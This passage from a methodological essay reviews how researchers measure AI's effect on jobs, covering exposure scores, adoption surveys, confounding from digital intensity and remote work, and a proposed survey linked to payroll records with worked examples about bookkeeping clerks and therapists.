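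Bonin and colleagues also found that AI-exposed industries lost employment relative to others. Only about a quarter of this gap arose because firms that adopted AI shrank more than similar firms. The rest arose because exposed industries contained more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. If an exposed industry lost 4 percentage points more employment than a less exposed one, adoption would explain about 1 point. A study that ranked industries by exposure could attribute all 4 points to AI.

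### What adoption stands for

A measure of AI adoption can still stand for digital intensity, just as an exposure score can. Pulito and colleagues found large differences between Danish firms that used at least one core AI technology and those that used none:

| Average per firm | Used core AI | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 63 | 25 |
| Digitalisation index (0–18) | 13.7 | 10.8 |
| Firms that call cloud computing important | 88% | 70% |
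| Staff with a bachelor's degree or higher | 47% | 28% |

The index measures how much of its information, for example on finance, staff and production, a firm keeps in digital form. A researcher who compares the two columns to find the effect of AI is also comparing larger, more digital firms with smaller, less digital ones. Pulito and colleagues measured staff and size in 2022, before the surveys. They measured digitalisation at the same time as AI use, so the data can't show which came first.

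Firms with different needs also use different kinds of AI. Firms with many science and engineering graduates were more likely to use core AI, while generative AI was more common in firms whose graduates had studied other subjects. A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and a manufacturer that trains a program to spot faulty parts would both report using AI, though the effects on their staff could be very different.

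Similar differences appear across the euro area. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports research that found larger and younger firms lead in adoption, as do firms in technology-heavy industries. Firms founded around or after late 2022 were especially likely to use AI. The Danish central bank's method can't include them, because a firm that didn't exist in 2021 has no earlier path to compare with.

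Schubert found that remote work also predicts AI adoption. According to UCLA Anderson Review's account of the same research, firms that invested heavily in remote work are now cutting remote hiring faster than others. American states with more remote work also have more businesses that use AI, according to figures that the writer Poleg compiled from government surveys in 2026. Poleg warns that such figures can't show which causes which.

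Remote work could also affect the central bank's result. If firms with many remote staff adopted AI in 2023 and also gradually learned that beginners do badly without colleagues nearby, they would hire fewer new people from 2023 onwards than their earlier trend implied, mostly in office jobs. Comparing firms with their own past wouldn't reveal this, because the lesson had not yet affected hiring in 2021 and 2022. Researchers who measure adoption instead of exposure therefore still have to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work.

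One way to reduce selection is to predict a firm's AI adoption from something the firm didn't choose. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) predicted AI use in European firms from the adoption rates of similar American firms, which a European firm's private hiring plans can't affect. Using data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US, they estimated that adoption raised output per worker by 4% and didn't reduce employment. But a software company in Germany and one in California have a lot in common besides AI, such as remote staff and digital products, so the estimate can still reflect differences between more and less digital kinds of firm.

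### Effects on firms and workers that don't use AI

Comparisons of adopters with non-adopters also miss any effect AI has on both groups. Humlum and Vestergaard call this the "missing intercept". They found an example in schools, where 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, largely from monitoring how their students used it. Across all 11 occupations, 4% of non-users reported new work.

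In employment data, the error can go in either direction. If adopting firms win customers and staff from their competitors, the non-adopters shrink and AI looks better for jobs than it is. If firms that haven't adopted AI stop hiring juniors because they expect to need fewer of them soon, both groups hire less and AI's effect looks smaller than it is. This could explain why early-career employment in Denmark fell at similar rates in both kinds of workplace.

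Humlum and Vestergaard give several reasons to think that such effects were small up to the end of 2024. The 11 occupations they studied kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and virtually all non-users said that AI had not affected their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard also argue that adopters affect other firms mainly by changing their own hiring or pay, and they found no change in either. This is a reasonable argument about competition between firms, but it doesn't rule out hiring cuts in anticipation of AI, which can happen without any change at adopters. The central bank's later data weaken the argument further, since small adopters did change their hiring. Some of the firms that the bank's industry comparison counts as shrinking for other reasons may also have lost business to competitors with AI.

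Finding a comparison group is also becoming harder. The share of Danish firms that use AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues no longer consider the remaining non-users a credible comparison. Repeating their method for the coding agents that spread in 2025 would mean comparing firms that had used chatbots for years with firms that had avoided AI altogether.

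## What a better measure would have to capture

As more firms take up AI, asking whether a firm uses it becomes less informative, because the answer doesn't distinguish a firm whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot for help from one that runs coding agents all day. The table lists eight requirements for a measure that could isolate AI's effect on work, and the mistake that each one prevents.

| The measure should | Otherwise |
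|---|---|
| Name the technology | A robot or an online shop can count as AI |
| Count only what AI adds to existing software | AI gets the credit for what older programs already did |
| Change as AI's abilities change | Researchers describe jobs in 2026 with a score from 2023 |
| Record actual use and its intensity | Someone who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a daily user |
| Separate handing a task over from getting help with it | Replacing workers and assisting them produce the same score |
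| Vary between workers and firms within an occupation | Nobody can compare users and non-users who do the same work |
| Cover a representative population | One company's customers stand in for all workers |
| Report uncertainty | Small differences between scores look real |

None of the measures described so far meets all eight, but researchers have recently made progress on each.

### Separating AI from other technology

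A better measure would have to name the technology clearly, which is difficult. The 2024 European Working Conditions Survey asked whether people used AI that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", with ChatGPT and Midjourney among the examples. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) notes that this wording could also cover recommendation systems or decision-support tools, though the examples probably make most people think of chatbots. Bick and colleagues instead define generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, then ask whether people use it for their job.

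Both surveys miss AI that workers don't notice, such as writing suggestions that appear automatically. Bick and colleagues therefore treat their figures as a lower bound.

A good measure also leaves out what older software already did. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) comes close to this by scoring each occupation at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out work on their own. It then uses the increase in the score from the first stage to the last, which removes features a job had all along, such as how digital or analytical it is. The increase had a correlation of 0.71 with which occupations now use generative AI, compared with −0.01 for the older machine learning score.

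Even after the subtraction, a researcher who uses the increase in scores is still largely comparing office work with other work. In the quarter of occupations whose scores rose most, 63% of workers have a bachelor's degree, compared with 11% in the quarter whose scores rose least. The baseline is also earlier AI, so the subtraction removes the effect of ordinary accounting software only if the models that rated the tasks included it in their estimates of how long the work takes now.

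### Keeping up with AI's abilities

Many studies still use the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in 2023. *AI Exposure Scores*, a review by Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), describes three limits of those ratings: they depend on American job descriptions, they assume that work divides into separate tasks, and they reflect what a language model could do in early 2023. By the time of the review, in June 2026, the best models scored 26% higher than GPT-4 on an index that combines many benchmarks.

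The review groups newer methods into four families:

- Some update the scores or test AI directly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.
- Others combine several scores, because a single score can be a poor guide.
- Others study how tasks fit together. Demirer and colleagues argue that AI takes over runs of consecutive steps, so the risk to a task depends partly on the tasks next to it.
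- The fourth family asks about workers. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 people about 844 tasks and found some that AI could do but that workers didn't want to give up.

Lund and colleagues' main complaint is that research written for policymakers still relies on the 2023 ratings and mostly ignores these methods.

Dominski and colleagues' score belongs to the first family. A language model split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into 99,157 smaller steps, and three models from different companies rated every step at each stage. They estimated how much of the time AI could save (A), whether AI could finish the step to a professional standard without a person (B), and whether people keep an advantage because the step needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment (C). For A and B, the models answered once on technical ability alone and once allowing for cost, regulation and the like, and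 the researchers kept the more cautious answer. Averaged over a task's steps, each rating runs from 0 to 100, and the score is:

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

Suppose AI could save 60% of the time a clerk spends on a task and complete 45% of the task alone, while people keep an advantage in 30% of it. AI then matches or beats people in the other 70%, so the score is (60 + 45 + 70) / 3, or about 58. The average occupation scored about 12 for older machine learning, 27 for chatbots, 36 for reasoning models and 45 for agents.

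The three researchers compared these increases with changes in employment in an American household survey between the first halves of 2023 and 2026. For every 12 points more that an occupation's score rose, its number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to occupations with similar workforces. Total employment didn't clearly change. The fall was concentrated among young people without a degree, and customer service representatives accounted for about a quarter of it. Computer occupations, whose scores rose most, accounted for only 2%.

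A 2025 version of the study pointed to a wider decline. In Lund and colleagues' summary, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The new version uses revised scores and more than a year of extra data, so the result in the June review is outdated.

Updating the score, however, made little difference to the finding on young workers. Dominski and colleagues found a somewhat larger decline, of 9 to 10%, using the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues or from Felten and colleagues. A score that changes over time is more useful for questions about timing, such as whether hiring changed when agents arrived, but so far only two quarters of data cover the period after agents came into wide use.

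### Recording how people use AI

According to Bick and colleagues, the share of American workers who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. But the average time users spent on it at work has been flat since November 2024, when comparable figures begin.

Company records can measure intensity more precisely. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia, 2026) links ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to workers' roles, and one of its samples covers more than 1,500 organisations and 17 million messages. People used the tool across job functions and levels of seniority, and early-career workers used it especially intensively. This bears on the dispute over junior hiring, but the records include only juniors who have a job, so they can't show how many juniors the same organisations would have hired without AI.

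Intensity alone doesn't show whether AI replaces a worker's effort or supports it. Massenkoff and McCrory gave more weight to tasks that people hand over to Claude. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures "delegated exposure" from the configurations people write for AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers probably write most of these, so the measure may provide little information about bookkeeping. A survey could ask every worker whether AI does a task and they check it, or they do it with AI's help. The answers still wouldn't show the effect on jobs, since a clerk who hands invoices over to AI may take on more clients.

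### Differences within an occupation

AI use varies a lot among people with the same job. Bick and colleagues found that about four out of five occupations had more than 20% of their workers using generative AI, but only about one in six had more than 70%. No task had more than 70% of its workers using AI for it. Most occupations therefore include many users and many non-users, but an occupational score gives everyone in an occupation the same number.

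*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) moves closer to the individual job by having a model extract and rate each job's tasks. Two bookkeeping clerks with different duties can then get different scores, although the scores still describe only what AI could do.

Cost also affects who uses AI. If AI can process an invoice for $2 and a clerk can do it for $1.50, the task is exposed, but the firm has no reason to switch. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) built an index that compares AI's productivity and cost with workers' productivity and wages. In a representative German survey, it explained almost 60% of the variation in AI use between occupations, compared with 14% for a model with exposure alone. But they inferred the cost of AI for each task partly from who used it, so some of the improvement may come from using adoption data to explain adoption.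 A stricter test would be whether the index predicts later adoption.

It is hard to cover everyone and also measure each job in detail. Platform records are detailed but leave out people who use other tools. Bick and colleagues survey about 5,000 adults at a time and weight the answers to match the population. They can't ask about every task, so they show each worker the ten most important ones for their occupation. For their Danish survey, Humlum and Vestergaard drew workplaces at random from official registers but covered only 11 occupations.

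### How certain the scores are

Ratings by language models can change for trivial reasons. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they gave the models news articles and research abstracts about what AI can do, along with facts about each occupation's working conditions, fewer than 1.6% changed.

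One research group argues that exposure scores should rest on outside evidence, that others should be able to inspect the reasoning, and that researchers should recheck the scores regularly. In 200 cases where the evidence changed the label, a majority of five human judges preferred the new label 70% of the time. However, all five judges belonged to the group, and stable labels can still be wrong if they are based on the same misleading articles each time.

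In November, the same three researchers tested the idea more thoroughly in *Who Counts as Exposed?*. Seven models rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks with and without the evidence. The evidence brought occupations' scores closer to actual use of Claude, but it didn't make the models better at telling which tasks people use Claude for, and in one of two comparisons it made them significantly worse. It mainly lowered the scores, from an average of 0.47 to 0.31.

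The index is designed for regular updates. A scheduled program collects new articles and rates a task again only if the most relevant passages have changed. Each release is dated, so others can compare releases task by task. The researchers publish two versions, one that uses no data on AI use and one fitted to data on Claude use. The fitted version shifts exposure towards higher-paid jobs, probably because Claude's users are concentrated there.

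They also show how much the results depend on the weight given to tasks that need extra software or image tools. The table shows how many American workers, in millions, are in occupations with a score above 0.5.

| Weight on tasks that need extra software or image tools | 2023 ratings | New index, no usage data | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
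| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions give a higher count of exposed workers than the 2023 ratings at a weight of 0, and a lower count at a weight of 1. No data can determine the right weight, because it depends on how much a possible future tool should count today. The researchers recommend publishing results for several weights, which would help readers more than a single precise-looking number.

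Survey estimates should come with margins of error too. Suppose 9 of 20 people in an occupation say they use AI. The estimate is 45%, but the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the true share could be from 23% to 67%. Bick and colleagues list adoption rates for occupations with as few as 20 responses, so a ranking of small occupations could easily be wrong.

### Four tests for a candidate measure

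A researcher can put any new measure through four tests before using it to study jobs.

A better measure would first have to predict reported AI use, preferably in data not used to build it. Dominski and colleagues' increase in exposure has a correlation of 0.71 with reported use, about the same as the 2023 scores (0.73 for the Eloundou score and 0.70 for the Felten score). The step from chatbots to reasoning models does slightly better, at 0.77. The more elaborate method therefore hasn't made the score much better at predicting who uses AI.

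The measure should also explain variation in AI use between occupations that measures of computer use, education and remote work don't. Suppose these three explain 55% of the variation. If adding the new score raises this to 57%, the score adds little. If the figure rises to 70%, the score explains a third of what was left. Frank, Ahn and Moro, whose work Lund and colleagues describe, ran a similar test on unemployment risk. Education, skills and region explained 57.5% of the variation, and adding a combination of five exposure scores raised this to 75.5%. The gain is large, but they gave the most informative scores more weight, which may have tailored the combination to the outcome. They also didn't try to predict AI use.

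A third test is whether the measure avoids pre-trends, meaning that it doesn't predict changes from before the technology existed. Dominski and colleagues found almost no link between the later rise in exposure and changes in young workers' employment from 2018–19 to 2021–22 (−0.7%, with a margin of error of about 4 points). But comparing only those two periods can miss a rise followed by a fall, which is what the payroll data show for young workers in exposed jobs. Researchers should also check the years in between, even though the pandemic makes them hard to interpret.

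Finally, the result should hold across raters and platforms. Dominski and colleagues' three models ranked occupations in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9, but gave different estimates of how much agents had added. Results differ more across platforms. When Bick and colleagues compared task-level use in their survey with records from Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot, every pairwise correlation among the four sources was below 0.4. A study that relies on one of these sources should at least repeat its analysis with another.

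### A survey linked to payroll records

A survey of workers and their employers, linked to monthly payroll records, could meet most of the requirements. It would ask about four things separately:

- AI: which tools people use, for how many hours, for which tasks, and whether they hand the task over
- other software: which programs the workplace uses, and when it introduced each one
- remote work: how many days a week people work from home
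- monitoring: whether software tracks workers, sets targets or allocates tasks.

In a better survey, employers would answer questions that workers often can't, such as whether a new accounting program contains AI. Workers would report tools that their employer never bought. The survey would go to randomly chosen workplaces and to everyone there in the relevant occupation, as Humlum and Vestergaard's did. The same workplaces would answer it every year, because people don't reliably remember which tools they used several years ago.

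The analysis would follow each workplace's staff in one occupation, such as the clerks at one firm:

Y_wt = α_w + γ_ot + β_A A_wt + β_S S_wt + β_R R_wt + β_M M_wt + ε_wt

Y is an outcome in workplace w and month t, such as the number of new hires under 25. A, S, R and M measure AI use, other software, remote work and monitoring. The term α_w removes permanent differences between workplaces, and γ_ot removes anything that affects the whole occupation o in the same month, such as a change in interest rates. β_A, the estimated effect of AI, comes from comparing workplaces whose AI use changed by different amounts, holding their other software, remote work and monitoring constant.

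Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and estimated that generative AI reduced working time by 3.8%. Workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job, and the amount they saved was almost unrelated to changes in their output. Payroll records alone would miss this because they would show the same hours and pay as before, so a better measure would also need survey questions about how people spend the time they save.

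### What it would show about the clerk and the therapist

For bookkeeping clerks, the design would allow a comparison that isn't possible with an occupational score. The invented figures below show how the number of young clerks hired each year, per 100 clerks employed, changed after some workplaces began using AI.

| | In the office every day | Mostly at home |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | −2 | −5 |
| AI | −4 | −8 |

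Among clerks who come in every day, hiring fell by 2 more where the workplace used AI, and remote work can't explain that difference. Among clerks who mostly work from home, the difference was 3. Without AI, remote work lowered hiring by 3. Adding the separate effects of AI and remote work to the background fall of 2 gives 7, but hiring fell by 8 where both were present. In this example, AI reduced hiring slightly more where people worked from home.

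The researcher could also compare offices that bought new accounting software with AI to offices that bought similar software without it. If hiring fell equally in both, the software would be a more likely cause than the AI. The comparison is worthwhile because bookkeeping clerks were among the largest contributors to the loss of young workers that Dominski and colleagues found in the most exposed occupations, yet clerical workers generally use AI less than their exposure scores predict. The survey would show whether clerks use AI that platform records miss, whether their software contains AI they haven't noticed, or whether hiring fell for some other reason.

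Exposure scores rank the family therapist's job anywhere from highly to barely exposed, and the survey would first settle that disagreement. If therapists use AI to write notes but not during sessions, researchers should compare those who use it for notes with those who don't, in practices with the same share of video sessions. Payroll records would show whether their hours or pay changed, and the survey could cover workload and exhaustion. This approach would miss self-employed therapists who aren't on a payroll.

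Therapists would make a poor comparison group for clerks, however, even if they hardly used AI, because demand for therapy can grow for reasons unrelated to bookkeeping. The choice of comparison group matters a lot in Dominski and colleagues' results. About two-fifths of their estimated decline among young workers comes from occupations with smaller increases in exposure, such as nursing, where young employment held up or grew. Comparing clerks with other clerks avoids this problem.

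### Objections to the design

AI often arrives with other software, which makes its separate effect hard to measure. If 95 of every 100 offices that adopt AI get it as part of a new accounting system, only 5 can show what AI does without that system. A large sample doesn't easily solve this. A survey the size of the Danish one, with about 25,000 answers spread evenly over 11 occupations, would have about 2,300 per occupation. Dividing those by whether people use AI, have new software, work remotely and are monitored makes 16 groups of about 140 people. The margin of error for a difference between two such groups could be about 12 percentage points, and in practice some groups would be almost empty. Researchers might then have to report the combined effect of AI and the changes that came with it, which is also the more sensible thing to measure when the AI works only as part of the new system.

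Firms also choose whether to use AI, and no survey question will fully reveal the hiring plans behind that choice. Exposure scores mostly avoid this problem, but using them to predict AI use brings back the confounders that the survey was meant to separate.

A more reliable solution is for an employer to introduce AI in random order. A company with 40 branches could give the tool to clerks in 10 randomly chosen branches each quarter and compare them with clerks in branches still waiting. The company would still choose whether to buy AI, but a branch's hiring plans would not affect when it got the tool. If every branch already had the same accounting software, the trial would also separate the effect of the AI from that of the software.

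Even a perfect measure of AI use wouldn't give researchers a comparison group that AI hasn't affected. If clerks everywhere lose jobs because clients start doing their own books with a chatbot, the design subtracts those losses as a change common to the occupation. The branch trial has the same problem, since the waiting branches lose those clients too.
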